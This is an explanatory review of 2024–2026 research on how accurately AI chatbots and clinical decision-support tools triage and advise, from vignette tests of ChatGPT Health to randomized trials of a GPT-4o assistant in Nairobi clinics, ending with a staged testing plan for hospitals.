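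## How safe is the advice that chatbots give to the public?

People who describe symptoms to a chatbot often want to know how soon they should see a doctor, a judgment doctors call triage. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more. In tests published in 2026, chatbots that received all the facts recognised most emergencies, but some missed emergencies that lacked the classic signs. When members of the public had to describe the problem themselves, their final answers reflected little of the chatbot's medical knowledge, at least with models from 2024.

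### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York began to test it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to assign each of the 60 vignettes a level of urgency:

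- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Half the vignettes had a single right answer. For the others, either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable. Sudden pain in the lower right abdomen, for example, could be rated C or D.

The team ran each vignette under 16 conditions, which combined four changes. The patient was Black or white, was a man or a woman, did or did not face an obstacle to getting care, and did or did not mention that family or friends had played down the symptoms. That made 960 responses. These are the results for the vignettes with a single right answer:

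| Right level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B (weeks) | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C (24–48 hours) | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D (emergency) | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The bottom row is the origin of the widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

### Two illnesses behind the 52%

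The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, which described either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that mostly affects people with type 1 diabetes.

| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

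Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot sent patients with ketoacidosis to hospital in 27 of 32 responses, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it didn't send them.

In the published peer reviews, one reviewer worried about the small number of emergencies. The researchers then tested four textbook emergencies (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Over all six illnesses, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of how often it would miss a real emergency, because both figures depend on which illnesses the researchers chose. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 conditions rarely changed the advice, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer separate tests.

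The asthma errors are still worrying. In the version with measurements, a 36-year-old has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The patient can breathe out at only about 60% of their usual best rate, and the carbon dioxide in their blood is slightly high. People having an asthma attack normally breathe fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level is a warning that their breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health called the raised level "an early sign you're not ventilating as well", but noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

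Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the system recognises classic emergencies but misses those where the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. Two illnesses are weak evidence for such a general pattern. But lack of medical knowledge can't explain the asthma reply, which described the danger correctly and then gave more weight to the absence of a more familiar warning sign.

The system's confidence didn't help identify its errors. Its confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100%, averaged 79.3% for correct advice and 76.1% for wrong advice. Given how much the ratings varied, that gap corresponds to an AUROC2 of about 0.6, little better than chance. Even this difference seems to come from some vignettes being easier than others. Within the same vignette, higher confidence did not predict a better answer.

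Mentioning that family or friends had played down the symptoms made a difference only in the borderline cases, where it raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. According to the paper's abstract, most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but the count was only 21 of 40, so the remark may have made the advice less stable without pushing it in one direction.

The researchers also tested a banner that is supposed to direct people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. They used two versions of each of seven scenarios, and the banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the person had thought of a method and in 25 of 128 when they had not, which is about the same rate. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, says the alerts were "inverted relative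 to clinical risk", but the study's counts don't show a clear inversion. "Erratic" would be a better description, which is still a serious fault in a crisis alert.

### A reply about the format of the test

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues in Australia published a reply in March 2026 and later expanded it. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), they object that the test was set up like an exam. ChatGPT Health had to pick one letter, use only the information in the message and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question. In earlier experiments with exam questions that had no right answer, the options on offer strongly affected what a model chose.

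Their first study compared these rules with ordinary messages in a patient's words, which the models could answer freely. It used 17 new scenarios and five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Average accuracy was 63.6% under the exam rules and 70.1% with natural messages, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 14.7 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.6.

The models recognised ketoacidosis in all 75 trials under the exam rules and all 50 with natural messages. But the case was much more obvious than the one in the Mount Sinai test, because the patient had gone three days without insulin, was vomiting and breathing fast, and had fruity-smelling breath. The result is therefore weak evidence about the milder case that ChatGPT Health sometimes missed.

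The most striking result came from an asthma case. The researchers kept the medical content the same and changed only the form of the answer, with 25 runs of each:

| Model | Sent to emergency care, one letter | Sent to emergency care, free answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
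| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

There is much less evidence against the other rules. When the researchers added only the ban on questions, GPT-5.2 still got 5 of 10 answers right, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 7. They didn't test the compulsory confidence score on its own. Lifting the ban could hardly have helped, because nobody was there to answer the model's questions.

### The same vignettes in four formats

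The first study used the researchers' own scenarios and changed several things at once. For the second, they gave six models the 60 original vignettes, without the added remarks or obstacles, in four formats. A doctor checked that the versions in a patient's words contained the same facts. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted all the free-text answers, including their own, into levels from A to D.

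| Wording | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with all the exam rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, the models did slightly worse with natural messages and free answers than with the exam format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their earlier claim that natural conversation "rescues" the models does not hold in general. They also softened the claim in the paper's original title that format, "not model capability", drives the failures.

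The ketoacidosis vignette that gave only symptoms shows how free answers can lower the score. When the models had to give a letter, they answered D in all 12 runs. In free answers, they typically wrote that it looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The two marking models had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions. One counted 3 of the 12 answers as D, and the other counted 6. Every answer they marked as under-triage was a C.

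Such advice may be reasonable as the start of a conversation. About 60% of the free answers depended on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. The doctor who reviewed a sample of 23 answers considered 20 safe. That doctor also thought C was acceptable for the asthma patient, which would make most of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors correct answers. However, this is the opinion of one doctor, who was also one of the researchers, whereas three physicians had agreed on the original levels.

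The reply gives good evidence that format affects triage scores, but weaker evidence that it caused ChatGPT Health's errors. In the asthma vignette with measurements, all six models chose D in all 12 runs under the original exam rules. ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of 16 responses to the same vignette, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. A weaker model could be part of the explanation, since the researchers' log lists a version of GPT-5 mini, which is smaller and older than the models in the reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region.

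Their results also include a clear case in which a remark playing down the symptoms misled a model. Across the 16 original symptoms-only variants of the ketoacidosis vignette, Claude Opus 4.6 advised emergency care in all eight without the remark but in only one of the eight with it. GPT-5.2 advised emergency care in all 16. The format was the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference.

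The effect of a forced choice also varies by model. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a follow-up on open models by the same lead researcher, found that multiple choice improved triage in two models and worsened it in a third, the smallest. Shuffling which letter stood for which triage level restored the smallest model's free-text accuracy, so its problem came partly from the letters themselves.

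### Answers from OpenAI and the original researchers

OpenAI criticised the Mount Sinai study on similar grounds. Its spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It added that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still working on safety before a wider release. These statements don't show how often the product gives the right advice after such a conversation, which OpenAI is in the best position to measure.

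Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to the reply, but they had already discussed the main objection with their peer reviewers. One reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and then converting its answers into levels. The researchers kept the forced choice because it made scoring reproducible and left less room for interpretation. They acknowledged that it could hide more cautious or conditional advice, and that they had not tried any other prompt.

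Their emergency results don't support their further argument that real users would probably fare no better because users' messages are less complete than the vignettes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 56% of responses when it had measurements and 47% when it had only symptoms, and all five of its ketoacidosis errors occurred when it had laboratory results. The difference could be chance, since there were only four vignettes, but it gives no reason to treat 52% as a minimum for real users.

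### Softer advice in free answers

A larger study, *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), helps to settle the effect of free answers. It combined 914 cases from five sources, including forum posts by real patients, and used the same four levels. It tested 12 models on 527 cases with a clear right answer, once requiring them to choose a letter and once letting them reply normally. The averages below are calculated from the results for each model.

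| | One letter | Ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, average of 12 models | 11.5% | 23.8% |
| Over-triage, average of 12 models | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Under-triage, Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% |
| Under-triage, GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Under-triage, GPT-5 mini | 16.5% | 28.6% |

Every model gave less urgent advice when it replied in its own words than in the other format. When the two formats disagreed, the reply in the model's own words was less urgent 91% of the time on average. This helped people with minor complaints, whom the models had often sent to a doctor unnecessarily, but it was a problem in emergencies. A typical faulty reply first suggested calling the doctor or visiting urgent care, and only later mentioned when to go to the emergency department.

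So making models pick a lettered answer probably doesn't exaggerate the number of missed emergencies in general, and may understate it. GPT-5 mini also had the highest under-triage rate of the eight commercial models when it had to pick a letter, which is consistent with ChatGPT Health's underlying model having contributed to its errors.

The scoring of ordinary replies is less certain because another model, GPT-4.1, rated their urgency. But its ratings matched those of human raters 75% to 84% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. It is harder to decide whether advice with the emergency warning near the end counts as under-triage. Such advice may be safe for someone who reads to the end and checks every condition, but it is dangerous for someone who acts on the first line.

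Linzmayer and colleagues also looked at cases without a clear answer. Five emergency physicians rated each of 667 cases and disagreed substantially on 217. On these cases, the models' answers varied less over five runs than the physicians' opinions did. A model that gives the same answer five times can therefore look certain about a case that divides experts, which is another reason not to treat consistency across runs as a sign that an answer is right.

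### High confidence in missed psychiatric emergencies

In psychiatry, a doctor often can't rely on laboratory results and has to judge urgency from what people say and do. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots make this judgment. The tests, run in March and April 2026, used 112 invented cases at four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each case into a long message, written as if from the patient or someone who knew them, with all the facts needed for the decision.

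The 15 chatbots gave usable answers in 415 emergency trials. In 23 of these (5.5%), the chatbot under-triaged the case, recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The true under-triage rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

The chatbots also had to rate their confidence. Of the 1,665 available ratings, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A service that sent only low-confidence cases to a clinician would have caught none of these emergencies.

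Of 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended care that was too urgent. All but about 73 confidence ratings were high, so at least 700 of the wrong answers must have come with high confidence. The chatbots did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting 19.6% right, though clinicians also disagreed more about cases in the middle of the urgency scale.

The chatbots mostly ranked the more urgent cases above the less urgent ones, but they set the threshold for each level too low. When the researchers adjusted each chatbot's levels by a fixed rule, accuracy rose and the chatbots missed no more emergencies than before. Like poor calibration, this kind of error is relatively easy to correct. However, the researchers tested the rule only on new wordings of the same cases.

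The missed emergencies resemble the asthma case. The chatbots often recognised that someone was getting much worse or could no longer keep themselves safe, but justified a less urgent level by pointing out that there was no active suicidal intent or violence. In both studies, the models seem to have given more weight to the absence of a well-known warning sign than to the danger itself. This may be inflexible reasoning, in which a model compares each case with a standard picture of an emergency. The evidence comes from the models' written explanations, which may not give the real reasons for their advice.

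Forced choice had little effect here. When the chatbots instead had to recommend the next step and its timing in one free sentence, they recognised 96.2% of the emergencies, compared with 94.4% when they picked a level. One sentence leaves little room to bury the urgent part under milder advice, which may be why free answers did no harm. (Three of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a health chatbot of its own.)

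The 5.5% and ChatGPT Health's 52% are not directly comparable, because the cases were so different. A better comparison for ChatGPT Health is OpenEvidence, the product for doctors, which under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the Mount Sinai vignettes, according to Weilnhammer and colleagues. The rate therefore depends heavily on the product, even on the same few cases.

### When people have to use the chatbot

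All these tests gave the chatbot a complete description of the problem and scored its reply. A real user has to decide what to mention and what to do with the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues studied these decisions with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache on a night out. Each participant read one or two of them and imagined being the patient. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that can search the web), or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches or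 their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
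| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one at choosing the level of care. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot.

Almost all the failures to name a relevant condition arose when people used the models, not from the models' own medical errors. The models alone missed a relevant condition only 5% of the time, but they mentioned one to participants about 26 percentage points less often than they named one alone, and participants' final answers included one at least 34 points less often than the models had mentioned one. Choosing the level of care was different, because the models were wrong 44% of the time even when they had all the facts, and better conversations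 could not have fixed those errors.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations to see where the exchange went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and in only seven of those 16 did the user add further symptoms later. A doctor would have asked for the missing information. Recognising that information is missing is a form of self-monitoring, so the failure is partly the model's, even though the user left out the facts.

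Other errors were plainly the model's. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model advised a participant in a British study to call a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The models also did little to help people choose among their suggestions. They mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants named at the end, 38.7% were relevant, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking the relevant suggestions. Useful confidence ratings might have helped them. When asked to explain their choice, one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

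The researchers collected data between August and October 2024, so the three models were old by the time the study appeared, and none was a reasoning model. Newer models would probably choose the right level of care more often when given the full scenario, and might ask better questions. But nobody can infer from their exam scores how much more they would help the public. The participants were also healthy people reading about someone else's symptoms. A person in real pain might describe it differently or take more care over the answer.

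Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the matching questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer. They also had a language model play the part of each participant. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and had difficulty with different scenarios. It is therefore risky to assume that systems such as MAI-DxO, which did well with simulated patients, would do as well with the public.

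## What has been found in working clinics and on real clinicians' questions?

The best evidence from working clinics comes from Kenya, where a model checked clinicians' notes while they saw patients. Independent doctors judged that clinicians who had this help made fewer errors, but researchers did not detect an effect on patients' health. No published study appears to link overconfidence or inflexible reasoning in a model to patient harm, and the studies in clinics did not measure either weakness.

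Researchers have also tested models on questions and cases that doctors wrote about real patients. These tests are closer to practice than exams are, but no patient's care depends on the answers.

### Products for doctors and general models

The *Nature Medicine* comparison in which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4% on MedQA had two more stages, one of which used HealthBench conversations. The researchers added the other after peer reviewers raised the problem of memorization. Spichak reports that it used 100 questions based on doctors' real queries. Twelve physicians rated the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. Three physicians rated each answer without knowing which system had written it.

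GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI at all three stages, according to heise's *Medicine*. MedQA therefore predicted which type of system would do better on real questions, but it poorly predicted the size of the gap on other tests. In the earlier version of the study, Vishwanath and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.8 points ahead of OpenEvidence on MedQA but 13.4 points ahead on HealthBench (87.7% against 74.3%).

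Writing style may have influenced the physicians' ratings. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that general models have an advantage in such ratings because they write more fluently. OpenEvidence has demanded a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest, but the researchers stand by their results.

Two weeks later, the preprint *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reported the opposite result. It used 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence. In a blinded test, 149 physicians compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenEvidence did best, but Spichak notes that the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians.

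The choice of questions may also have favoured OpenEvidence. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for tricky cases. If other doctors do the same, the questions they send to OpenEvidence will include many look-ups, which suit a system built on medical literature. There is only one study on each side, so it is unclear whether a system's rank on exams predicts its rank on doctors' real questions.

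### Harm from what a model leaves out

Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested whether models' advice could harm patients. They used 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist at Stanford, and changed some details to protect the patients' identities. They listed 4,249 things a doctor might do, and three physicians rated each one on whether its benefits outweighed its harms. A model could err by recommending something harmful or by leaving out something necessary.

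In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to a cancer drug infusion, and her doctor asked whether she could continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting her oncologist and an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction, which was counted as harmful.

The first version of the study covered 31 models. The best model made at least one potentially severe error in about 9% of cases, and the worst did so in 22%. Recommending nothing would have led to such an error in about 29%. The best model scored 9.7 points higher on safety, on a scale from 0 to 100, than ten internal medicine doctors who answered 30 of the cases without AI.

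Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors. That figure partly reflects the test, because a program that picked actions at random would have made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission. The marking program also often counted an action as missing when a model implied it without stating it.

Scores on MedQA's exam questions had no significant correlation with safety or with the completeness of a plan. They correlated only with restraint (0.51), which here means avoiding actions of doubtful value. The paper's summary gives correlations of 0.61 to 0.64 between safety and existing benchmarks, but those benchmarks were a set of difficult science questions and a website where people vote for the better of two replies. With so few models, the study could have missed a modest link between MedQA and safety, but a hospital could not rely on MedQA to choose the safest model.

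Wu and colleagues did not measure the models' confidence. A model that left out a test might have settled on one diagnosis too early, which would be a form of rigidity, or it might only have kept its reply short.

In the 2026 revision of NOHARM, several clinical tools did better than the leading general models, contrary to the *Nature Medicine* comparison. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement, since NOHARM gives credit for covering every important action in a difficult case and none for fluent writing.

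### Good advice that doctors left out

The revised version also includes a randomized experiment with 101 practising doctors. Each wrote plans for six of the cases: two with ordinary reference works, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window, and two with any resources they liked. Access to AI improved the plans.

The doctors could have gained much more from GPT-5.4. They left out many appropriate actions that it had suggested, and those who used the chat sent only 1.8 messages per case on average. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than both they and GPT-5.4 did. Because the scoring penalised harmful actions as well as omissions, this means the doctors lost more points by rejecting good suggestions than they gained by rejecting bad ones. The experiment doesn't show how often they caught a dangerous suggestion.

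### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who treat patients independently after three years of study and a supervised year of practice. Penda built AI Consult, a tool in which GPT-4o checks each part of a patient's record as the clinician completes it. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may ignore, and a red alert interrupts the work until the clinician acknowledges it.

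Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed that he had been born with a heart defect.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested the tool in 15 of the clinics. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the model ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered almost 40,000 visits in early 2025. 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of 5,666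 visits.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Approximate error rate without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 57% and 49% |

The error rates are calculated from the published reductions. They depend on the physicians' judgment, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Better record-keeping may explain part of the improvement, because the physicians saw only the notes and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones (about 600 characters versus 490 by the end). OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped run it.

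The tool reduced errors much less in its first month, when the reductions were only 6.4% for diagnostic errors and 4.3% for treatment errors, small enough to be due to chance. At first, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, had colleagues coach the clinicians, and showed them how their handling of alerts compared with that of their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

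Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. In the group with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. However, a typical visit took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients.

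### A trial of patients' health

A later trial in the same network used patients' health as its main measure. The University of Birmingham, in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, calls it one of the first randomized trials in the world to do this for generative AI. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days.

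Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. Failures included deaths and symptoms that did not clear up. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. For example, one clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it.

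The trial was too small to settle the question because treatment rarely fails in primary care. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

Reviewers did find better notes in a sample of 2,000 visits. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the tool made no clear difference to whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosed high blood pressure or recognised malnutrition in children. Some of these patient groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues also used no incentives to encourage clinicians to follow the advice, unlike Penda in the earlier study.

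### Did clinicians catch the model's mistakes?

The most direct evidence comes from a review of an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians examine 1,469 visits from 2024. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians avoided the advice in 48 of those visits, but their final notes reflected it at least partly in the other 67 (58%). Follow-up found no harm to those 67 patients.

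The clinician's first notes contained a safety risk in 547 visits, and the model's advice reduced the risk in only 118 of them (22%). The researchers conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

Inertia may explain much of that difference. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of visits. The researchers re-examined the most serious cases of harmful advice and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who ignored the model would then seem to have followed its harmful advice and rejected its helpful advice. In such cases the model failed to catch the clinician's error, but it may not have changed what the clinician did.

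In the randomized trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The reviewers thought 72% of the clinicians' responses were unjustified. Since most alerts were sound, clinicians must have ignored good warnings far more often than they accepted bad ones.

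### An assistant inside hospital records

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a Brussels hospital, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, that can search a patient's records and the medical literature. Griot also led the MetaMedQA study. In a one-month pilot, 28 doctors had 482 conversations with the assistant. About 59% were requests to summarise records or find information in them, and 25% were about possible diagnoses. The hospital then opened it to all its clinicians, and 1,028 people used it over the next five months.

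The researchers wanted to learn whether doctors would use the assistant, so they did not measure its accuracy or its effect on patients. Doctors could rate each reply, but in the pilot they rated only 47 of 815, and 25 of those ratings were favourable. The most common specific complaint was that replies left things out. One doctor reported that the assistant had invented a statement that colleagues were considering palliative care, but added that the statement happened to be true.

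The doctors rated too few replies to show how many errors they caught. A doctor who gives no rating may have checked the reply and found it sound, noticed a mistake and moved on, or missed a mistake. Replies with favourable ratings can also contain errors. One doctor approved an answer but commented that it had misdescribed a patient's eye operation. The surgeon had operated on two muscles, but the assistant attributed both steps to one of them.

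### Traces of the two weaknesses

The colours of AI Consult's alerts are the nearest thing to a test of confidence in these clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the model's final colour for each part of a visit with the physicians' ratings:

| Physicians found an error in | Final colour red | Final colour yellow | Final colour green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
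| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours gave useful information about everything except the choice of tests. But a clinician who took a green tick as proof of good treatment would have been wrong about a third of the time, by the physicians' standards. This is also not a test of self-monitoring in the strict sense, because the colours are ratings of the clinician's work and don't show how far to trust the model's own advice.

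The only evidence of rigid reasoning is anecdotal. In the 2024 review, the model flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although somewhat lower readings are normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. A Penda clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes said that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. In Brussels, the assistant suggested guarding against bone loss in a woman on hormone therapy for breast cancer. Her doctor pointed out that her drug, tamoxifen, strengthens bones, unlike other hormone therapies.

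In each case, the model seems to have applied a common rule without adjusting it for the circumstances, much as models did on mARC-QA. Nobody counted how often this happened, and there is no report that any of these three mistakes hurt a patient.

Penda's safety reports from the 2025 study describe two deaths, and the model had flagged danger in both cases. One patient was a baby with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool. The model produced several red alerts, but the display was unreliable at that stage and the clinician may never have seen them. The other patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without the tool and so was not shown the alerts.

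The model missed the problem in three other reports, including one in which a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The reviewers found no case in which the model's advice created a new risk. They did not establish why it missed the three problems, so either overconfidence or rigid reasoning may have been a cause.

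## How can these weaknesses be found before a system is used on patients?

A hospital can look for both weaknesses with a series of tests, since no single test can find both, starting with cheap ones that put no patient at risk. Altered exam questions can expose overconfidence and rigid reasoning before anyone installs the system. Later tests show whether the same faults appear with real records and real users. A system that passes every test may still have rare, serious faults, because ruling those out takes thousands of cases.

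### From written cases to live records

Suppose a hospital wants a model to advise on abdominal pain. It could run these tests, listed roughly in order of cost and risk:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altered exam questions | Whether the model drops a familiar answer that no longer fits, or declines when no option is right | How often such cases occur among real patients |
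| Vignettes with graded evidence | Whether confidence falls when evidence is weak or conflicting | Whether it also falls with untidy clinical notes |
| Confidence checks by specialty and case type | Where the model is confidently wrong | Kinds of patient missing from the test |
| Simulated conversations | Whether the model asks for missing facts before it decides | How real people describe their symptoms |
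| Tests with real users | What people tell the model and what they do with its advice | How people behave when they are really ill |
| Silent running on live records | How well the model does on the hospital's own patients | How clinicians would respond to its advice |
| Supervised use with limits | Effects on decisions and on patients | Failures too rare to appear among the patients treated |

The first three tests need only written cases. The hospital could write 50 new pairs like the two versions of the invented vignette, in which surgeons have removed either the man's appendix or his tonsils, and keep them offline so that no model can train on them. It could also vary the evidence in steps, as in Nazzal's vignettes, by leaving out the movement of the pain, then leaving out the fever, and then adding a normal white blood cell count. The model's confidence in appendicitis should fall at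 each step. The hospital's doctors should rate the same versions so that the hospital knows how large a fall to expect.

The format of these tests should match the product, because a model can give different advice when it has to choose from multiple-choice answers. In simulated conversations, the patient should mention the missing appendix only if the model asks about past operations. Tests with real users must follow, because simulated users did much better than real people in the study by Bean and colleagues.

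In a silent trial, the model processes each new patient's record, but nobody treating the patient sees its advice. Researchers later compare the advice with what the patient turned out to have. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) calls this shadow deployment and recommends it, along with simulation, before hospitals rely on systems that act on their own.

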